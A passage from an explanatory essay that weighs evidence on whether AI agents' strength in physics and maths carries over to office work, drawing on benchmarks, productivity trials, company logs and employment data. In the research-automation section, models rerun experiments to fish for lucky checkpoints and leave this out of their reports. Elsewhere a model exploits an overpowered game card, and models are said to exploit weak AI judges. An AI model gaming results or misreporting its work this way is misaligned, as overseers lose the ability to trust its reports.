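| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Astra's better run cost $116, or about $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found the mistakes there.

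These calculations are demanding computer work, and Astra probably outperforms nearly every physicist at them. No physicist would have the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50. But nobody timed people on the same problems, so the comparison relies on the experts' estimates.

### Exact problems and checkable answers

With a conjecture or a physics calculation, people know exactly what would count as a solution and can check a proposed one. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems whose answers were simple to verify and hard to guess, and converted formulas into numbers to make marking easier. A client who asks an accountant to "get the books ready for the bank" has not said exactly what is needed and has no correct answer to check the work against.

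Checkable answers also make a task easier to train for. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a scoring program marks each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely. If 5 of 64 attempts reach the right answer, training pushes the model towards what those five did and away from what the other 59 did. Training has to repeat this over a huge number of problems, so the scoring program must be fast, cheap to run and hard to fool.

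Reinforcement learning works more easily when success can be confirmed quickly, as a proof checker can do for a proof. Tax advice is much harder to mark, because the authorities may not examine a return for years, and a confident letter can persuade a reader who doesn't know the law. Companies can train on the verdicts of human or AI judges instead, but a model may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, such as a tendency to reward attractive files. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as another case where success takes too long to confirm for reinforcement learning to work easily.

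The recent record fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress up to April. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, as companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, and on three of the measures they improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

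The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although a program can score it too. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. The gains from reinforcement learning may depend on practice under similar conditions as well as on checkable answers. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

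Astra also does worse on less tidy scientific work. Terminal-Bench-Science takes its tasks from researchers' own workflows in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Claude Opus 5 did best of the models tested on the first version, completing 30% of the 70 tasks. OpenAI later reported 64.6% for Astra, a big improvement but far below the 98% it scored on physics calculations.

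None of this shows that AI is bad at office work. Many office tasks contain parts that a program can check, such as whether a ledger balances or a formula gives the right total. The best models also do well on GDPval, where human professionals judge work on office tasks that have no answer key, so some ability has evidently carried over from checkable work to other work. The objection is a reason to think AI could be far better at mathematics than at accounting, but measuring that gap requires testing AI on accounting.

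### One good attempt is enough for a proof

If 10,000 agents independently try to prove a theorem, each with a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995% (1 − 0.999^10,000). A proof checker can reject the failed attempts, and people hear only about the one that worked.

Now suppose a payroll system calculates 10,000 payslips and gets each one right with a probability of 99.9%. It will make ten mistakes on average, and somebody has to find them or ten people get the wrong pay. The mathematical agents fail 99.9% of the time and still achieve something historic, while the payroll system succeeds 99.9% of the time and may still cause trouble every month. (The real Navier–Stokes agents may well have shared their findings, so the calculation shows only why a proof can tolerate a high failure rate.)

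This objection applies to the famous proofs but not to *TheoPhysEval*. Astra had one attempt at each problem and got 49 right. Because there were so few problems, its true success rate on similar ones could be as low as about 89%, but that would still be impressive for work that takes an expert a day.

Some of the other models' errors would worry an employer more. On one problem, Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a published paper instead of using the data specified in the prompt. On another, Gemini and GLM used formulas for five-dimensional space without adapting them to the four dimensions in the question. An office agent could make the same kind of mistake by writing a letter with the tax rate from last year's template instead of the one in the client's email. Without an answer key like a benchmark's to expose the error, the office might send the letter uncorrected.

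### Long chains of steps

Most jobs involve a sequence of tasks, and longer sequences are more likely to contain an error. At 95% accuracy per step, the ten-step job described earlier comes out right about 60% of the time, and a set of monthly accounts with 20 steps comes out right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody catches them, and both assumptions can be badly wrong.

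In METR's repeated runs, models tended to either always succeed or always fail on the same task, which suggests that errors often cluster. Suppose an agent gets all 20 steps right for 19 clients and every step wrong for the twentieth, whose records are in a format it can't read. It gets 95% of steps right and completes 95% of the jobs. If it instead made one mistake for each client, it would still get 95% of steps right but complete none of the jobs.

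Catching errors matters just as much. If the agent or a colleague finds and fixes a share *c* of the errors before they do any harm, the chance that the whole job is right becomes (1 − 0.05(1 − *c*))^20, still assuming independence:

| Share of errors caught | Jobs completely right |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% |

An agent that catches four errors in five does as well as one that never checks its work but gets 99% of steps right.

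Uncaught errors can do more damage than the simple calculation suggests, because later steps build on earlier ones. GLM 5.3 did worse on the physics problems with web search than without it. Chandra and colleagues trace most of that difference to a set of linked problems in which the model got a sign wrong early and carried the mistake into later answers. A wrong opening balance could spread through a company's accounts in the same way.

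But a formal proof is also a long chain, and one invalid step ruins it. AI can produce such proofs partly because a checker catches each invalid step. So the computer-checked proofs are good evidence that AI can handle long chains when something reliable catches its errors. Bank statements can be used to check some of an accountant's work in this way, but a sales forecast has no similar check. As models get better at finding their own mistakes, this objection will weaken even for work that no program can check.

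### The parts that AI can't do

Even an agent that does most of a job perfectly can leave a bottleneck. Suppose an accountant preparing a small firm's annual accounts spends 30 hours entering, reconciling and drafting, and 10 hours asking the owner about unexplained payments and agreeing how to treat them. If AI does the first part instantly but can't do the second, the 40-hour job still takes 10 hours. The accountant is then four times as fast, and further improvement in the first part can't make the job any faster.

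If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours and the rest stays the same, the work gets done at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That limit is twice as fast when AI takes over half the hours, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%, so automating the last few parts of the work has the largest effect.

Economists have studied this problem in production generally. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Charles Jones (2011) compares an economy to a chain in which one failed link can sharply reduce output. A factory with excellent machines produces little if the electricity keeps failing, and more machines won't help.

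*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one bad task can ruin the product however well people do the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a consulting report involves four tasks and human consultants do each at 90% quality. The report keeps 66% of its full value (0.9^4). If AI does three tasks perfectly and the fourth at 30%, the report keeps only 30%, so AI alone does worse than the people even though it beats them at three of the four tasks. If a person does the fourth task and AI does the others, the report keeps 90%.

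The person's skill at the remaining task also becomes more valuable. When the other three tasks are at 90%, raising the fourth from 80% to 90% adds 7% of the report's full value. Once AI does the other three perfectly, the same improvement adds 10%.

For now, this argument shows that beating people at most tasks isn't enough to replace them. It doesn't identify any task at which AI is worse, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. It also assumes the job won't change. If a firm's owner labeled every payment in an app when making it, most of the ten hours of questions would disappear without any improvement in AI.

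### Judgement

Deciding what is worth doing is a likely weakness of AI agents, because exactly stated problems don't require it. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists reach a concrete calculation only after they have built a theory, asked a good question of it and turned the question into something they can compute. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and when asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues couldn't measure any of this and accept that other physicists may have had different experiences. But autonomous agents haven't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite calculating so well.

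METR has tried to measure judgement. In one of the tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of a new researcher's proposals METR would find useful. Another test compared models directly with people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

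*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also compares models with people. A model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. These models were much better than their predecessors at mathematics, but they don't seem to have improved at this kind of judgement.

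*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

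The two results can both be right because the tests measure different abilities. *TASTE* requires a model to predict what experts will value without trying the idea, while *TasteVal* lets it run an experiment, see the result and choose the next one. A marketing agent might similarly be very good at choosing which advertisement to test next but poor at predicting which of two strategies will look wise in five years. Current AI does have some judgement, since Opus 5.5 beat experts at one valuable form of it.

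#### Complete research projects

A whole research project combines judgement with execution. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to refine a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

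Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training and excluded gains due to chance. It seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which gave random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

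Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. They also found that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. Their test was one task based on one paper, and a different paper could have changed the result a lot.

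*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Each agent worked for up to six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help but fell short on the research. Employers should perhaps expect the same in other work. An agent might be able to build any dashboard the sales team describes but not yet be able to tell which one would help.

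### Learning from experience

A new bookkeeper makes many mistakes in the first month and fewer in the sixth. A model's network usually stays the same between training runs, so an agent has to learn on the job by keeping notes or using what is still in its input.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of this ability in which a model plays the same complicated board game repeatedly and takes notes between attempts. Epoch AI chose the game because few models are likely to have memorised something so obscure, and because it relies mostly on cards, so a model with poor spatial reasoning isn't at much of a disadvantage.

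Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that frontier models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert players. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in more than half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and do so almost as much as people. The objection that AI doesn't learn from practice looked strong in July, but by the end of the year it was much weaker on this test.

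*EdgeBench*, from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, supports the same conclusion. It lets agents work in an environment for a long time and measures how fast their performance improves. Across several generations of frontier models, this rate of improvement has roughly doubled every three months.

A board game gives clearer and faster feedback than most jobs. The player knows the rules and soon sees the consequences of a bad move. A new employee has to notice that a colleague's short reply meant annoyance, or that a customer left because of something that happened months earlier. The new results show that models can learn from repeated practice with clear feedback. This makes it more likely that models will learn from an employer's corrections, but nobody has yet shown that they do so as well as a new employee.

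### The case for general ability

People who accept the inference from science to office work have a good reply to these objections, which is that AI systems that improve at one thing usually improve at most others too. OpenAI didn't build Astra specifically for mathematics, and Astra both leads on hard mathematics and scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench's office workflows.

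Protein design is another example of this breadth, because biologists usually do it with specialised AI models. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI showed that its general models could do much of the work through reasoning and code, although specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound. That rate is useful to a laboratory that can make 50 designs and keep the five or six that work, but it would be useless for processing invoices. Still, the result suggests that a model can work in a technical field without special training for it.

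The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the idea of general ability into a number. It combines scores from many benchmarks by assuming that each model has a single level of ability, *θ*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *b*, and a slope, *a*. The model's predicted score is then

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November 11 edition of *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the trend for earlier reasoning models predicted.

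If one index predicts scores in many fields, a breakthrough in mathematics is evidence of progress elsewhere. But new models are larger, have more training data and go through more training of every kind, so they could improve at both mathematics and bookkeeping without progress in one causing progress in the other. Children's height and vocabulary similarly both increase with age. The index also can't include abilities that no benchmark measures, such as persuading a colleague to send a late report.

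The original inference would fail even if the index described AI perfectly, because tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for AI, and vice versa. Suppose a model has an ability of 170 and takes two tests, each with a slope of 0.2. If the physics test has a difficulty of 150 and the office test has a difficulty of 172, the model should score 98% on physics and 40% on office work. These figures are close to Astra's real scores on *TheoPhysEval* and AutomationBench, but invented numbers like these can easily be chosen to fit any pair of scores. A model with a single general ability could therefore be superhuman at physics and mediocre at office work.

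The same example shows why general ability is a much stronger argument about the future than about the present. A model with an ability of 180 would score 83% on the office test, more than double. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of ten points would take less than nine months. If ability is that general, progress in science is a reason to expect that AI may soon do well at office work it does badly today.

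### AI that speeds up AI research

Success in science could also matter indirectly. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, it could help build models that match people at the work where AI still falls short, including accounting and design.

There are signs that this has begun. In its study of Anthropic, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the rough doubling in the company's pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI (about 2^0.8). They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather use only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

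Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up work on the next, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In that case, present models' weaknesses in judgement or design might matter only briefly. Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

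One reason for doubt is that AI research has weak links too. Epoch AI has divided it into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. If AI instantly did tasks that take 80% of researchers' time, and the others took as long as before, research would be only five times as fast. Experiments also need computing power and time to run, however quickly a model plans them. Models did poorly in Owen and Bye's test, which suggests that inventing new training methods may be one of the slow parts, although stronger internal models may already do better than the ones they tested.

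METR's estimate also applies most clearly to well-specified tasks, so doubling the pace on those would not necessarily double it on office work that is hard to check. Faster research could produce better ways to train models for such work. But feedback would sometimes still be slow, and even a superhuman researcher might have to wait years to learn whether tax advice survived an audit.

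## What workplaces show

Companies have used AI agents for real work on a large scale since 2025, but they rarely compare the AI's performance with people's. Most workplace evidence concerns people who work with AI, or how many people firms still employ. If a translator gets through twice as many pages by correcting an AI's drafts, the AI is clearly useful, but it may still translate less well than the person correcting it.

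| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | How much time AI saves the people who use it | How well AI does alone, and what happens on tasks that people keep out of the trial |
| Company logs | How often agents finish the work that staff give them | Whether a person would have done better, and what staff don't hand over |
| Output counts | How much more a workforce produces | What the extra output is worth |
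| Employment figures | How many people firms pay | Whether AI could do their jobs |

### Trials with programmers

A controlled trial assigns AI at random, so the people who get it shouldn't differ systematically from the others in skill or enthusiasm. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three such trials with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those given an early tool that suggests code as the programmer types completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was ten percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

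METR's early 2025 trial became much better known because it found the opposite. Sixteen experienced programmers picked 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the programmers believed that AI had sped them up. The result is now dated because it concerned the tools of early 2025, and it came from people who knew their code extremely well.

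METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the trial had lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

#### When people refuse to work without AI

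A trial like this needs people to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of programmers wouldn't agree to that. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. AI cuts three of them to half an hour and doesn't help with the other seven, so it reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of more than a fifth. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of a trial of AI, the trial will show no saving.

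*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this. AI sped up the work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. They presumably expected even larger savings on the tasks they withheld, though nobody knows whether AI would have delivered them.

The refusals are weak evidence that AI helps, since people turned down paid work to avoid working without it. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Programmers can also prefer AI because it makes work less tiring, even if it doesn't make them faster.

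Timing the work has become harder too. METR notes that many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and all three finish, each task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of human attention.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR's staff, who knew that beliefs and measurements had differed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

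A newer design compares people using different AI models, so no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study shows how much a better model can matter when the task stays the same, but it was a pilot on a single, easily checked task and can't show how either group compares with people who have no AI.

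### OpenAI's records of its own agents

An AI company's logs cover work that somebody really wanted done. OpenAI published two reports on its researchers' use of coding agents in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out in September, and a second report with the same main title followed on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates of how often agents completed a task with no human intervention:

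| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These percentages depend on how OpenAI judged success. For the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that decided whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. An AI judge may also be too lenient, as the one for the Remote Labor Index was. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison and warned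 that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The agents improved by more than the table suggests if researchers moved on to harder tasks of the same length, and by less if researchers learned which tasks to avoid giving them.

Agents do worse on this work than on METR's tests, but a result counted as a failure in OpenAI's logs can still be useful. A researcher may have stepped in just once to correct a misunderstanding. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

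The logs also contain no human baseline, and OpenAI's researchers don't always finish a task unaided either. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, apparently because agents had become so good at such troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

In a survey in the November report, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies they think agents multiply each person's output by at least 1.67 (1/0.6). That is within the range in METR's survey, but it is an opinion from people who work for the company that makes the agents.

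OpenAI reports that its average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their AI output with its coding agent, Codex. This is good evidence that agents are useful outside programming, but it doesn't show how often the work was right, because usage figures include bad drafts as well as good ones.

Outsiders can rarely check such records, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's study of the company.

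### Where programmers' extra output goes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

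People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The effect of AI itself is less certain than the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two alternative methods gave much smaller average effects, 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

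The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, so a stable reversal rate is less reassuring when people review less of the code.

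#### From writing code to releasing software

A pull request is still only a step toward finished software. Programmers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day, according to MIT Sloan, but the amount of software reaching users hasn't grown nearly as much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens to the gain, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

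The table shows the factor by which developers' output changed after 21 to 30 weeks. The last column combines the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a version published for users.

| Stage | Interactive agents only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
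| Commits | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The drop from lines to files is the largest, but part of it may not be a real loss, since agents tend to write wordy code. From commits onwards, most of the gain with all three tools disappears after the pull request, when someone has to review the change, combine it with other people's, and decide whether the product is ready. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read.

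Demirer and colleagues describe this with a production function, a formula for how much a stage produces from the work it receives and the human effort at that stage. They fitted it to the autocomplete data. If human effort stays the same and the incoming work grows by a factor *x*, the standard version of the formula with their fitted values gives growth in output of

(0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

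When *x* is 3.3, roughly the growth in lines of code with autocomplete, the next stage produces about 1.5 times as much, which matches the observed growth in files. As *x* grows without limit, the first term vanishes and output approaches about 1.6 times the original. In this real-industry example of the weak-link argument, even unlimited free code would raise the next stage's output by less than 60%, as long as people worked there as before.

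Agents already do better than the formula predicts because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing whole pull requests. So the limit can move as AI takes on review and testing.

The release count probably understates the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year even if each one contains twice as many improvements. The figure of 1.3 also leaves out any releases made possible by agents working on their own. But Demirer and colleagues found even less change in what reached consumers. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps, even good ones. The app stores also don't include software that firms write for themselves.

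All of this evidence comes from programming, where AI is most advanced, and the developers in the GitHub data used tools from 2025 or earlier. It shows that AI had removed much of the work of writing code, but not most of the work of producing software.

### Employment

If AI were replacing people at computer work, employment should eventually fall in the jobs most exposed to AI. Three studies from 2026 found mixed evidence of such a decline, mainly among young workers.

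"No Widespread Displacement…", an August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below their peers'. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to a November report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

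The American and French results could mean that AI now does some of the work firms used to give beginners, or that firms stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do that work soon. An experienced employee with AI may also be able to take over a junior colleague's tasks even if AI couldn't do them alone. So even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, that wouldn't show that AI outperforms a 24-year-old analyst.

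The latest national figures show a weak job market but no collapse. HRD America reported in December that US unemployment was 4.0% in November and that employers had cut 6,000 jobs. According to *Fortune*, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month out of roughly 160 million US payroll jobs. Because the count relies on companies' own explanations, it may include layoffs that struggling firms wrongly blame on AI and miss jobs lost when firms stop replacing people who leave. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI can eliminate office jobs without raising total unemployment.

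### Would the jobs have vanished?

Sceptics can use these figures to argue that AI doesn't do computer work better and more cheaply than people. If it did, the argument goes, firms would have replaced the people, and they haven't.

People can do 37% of US jobs, or nearly 60 million, entirely from home. If AI had displaced a tenth of those workers and none had found another job, the unemployment rate would be about 3.5 percentage points higher. Unemployment has not risen by anything like that much, so AI is not yet replacing computer workers on a large scale. This doesn't show that AI couldn't replace them, because firms might have several reasons to keep people whose work AI could do.

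Companies take time to adopt AI. The company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited access to AI tools and a direct order from its leaders, and it took ten months to double its pull requests. Most firms have neither. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for about ten weeks when the US government counted November's jobs, so those figures contain almost no information about what Astra can do. They are better evidence about the models of 2024, which firms have had time to try.

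Someone also has to be liable for the work. A client can sue an accountant or complain to a professional body, and many countries allow only a qualified auditor to sign an audit. These rules explain why a firm keeps some accountants, but not why it keeps as many as before. If AI did the work reliably, one person could sign for far more clients.

The cost of AI can also protect jobs. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while an office worker on $60,000 a year earns about $260 per working day. But the researchers' agents do much more work than one clerk, and falling prices should soon make cost less of an obstacle for routine tasks.

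Lastly, cheaper work can create more demand for it. Suppose AI multiplies what each worker produces by *g*, firms cut their prices in proportion, and every 1% fall in price raises demand by about *ε* percent. The number of workers needed then changes by a factor of *g*^(*ε* − 1). If productivity doubles:

| *ε* | Change in workers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% fewer |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | 41% more |

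A town's demand for tax returns hardly depends on the price, but a firm might order three times as much software if the price halved. Speakers at a panel hosted by OpenAI similarly distinguished work that is prone to automation from work for which demand expands, and argued that wide use of AI need not bring immediate job losses.

New demand explains stable employment well when AI does only part of a job, because each extra order still needs some human work. It explains much less if AI does the whole job better and more cheaply, because AI could then handle the extra orders too. People would keep those jobs mainly where computing power was scarce or customers wanted a person.

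Unchanged employment is fairly strong evidence against the claim that AI has for years been able to replace most office workers at a competitive price. It is very weak evidence about whether a model released in September can do a bookkeeper's tasks.

### Telling lack of ability from slow adoption

The clearest evidence comes from employers who have already tried to hand work over to AI. OpenAI researchers have had to step in after giving an agent a three-hour task, and at Epoch AI, all six models in Hong's November test fell short. Lack of ability, or at least of knowledge about the workplace, explains both results better than slow adoption does, because neither regulation nor a cautious manager caused them.

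Another test is whether the gains come with new models or with practice. If firms are slow to learn, the benefits should keep growing even when the model stays the same. If the model's ability is the limit, the benefits should jump when a better model comes out. Demirer and colleagues found that among the first users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off under two successive models, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. Early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise.

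He et al. saw a different pattern, in which each developer's gain grew with accumulated use. But the models improved over the same months, and a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so their data can't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Both probably matter. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 suggests that an employer could test this more cleanly by randomly assigning an old or a new model to people doing the same work and following them for several months.

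New firms could provide the most convincing evidence, because they have no old software or existing staff to protect. Suppose a bookkeeping firm that opened in 2026 serves as many clients with five people as an established rival does with 50, at a lower price and with no more errors. The rival's staffing would then mostly reflect slow adoption. If the new firm instead had to keep hiring bookkeepers to correct its agents' work, the agents wouldn't yet be good enough. The key measure is the hours of human work per set of accounts that a client accepts, including time spent on checking and on discarded results.
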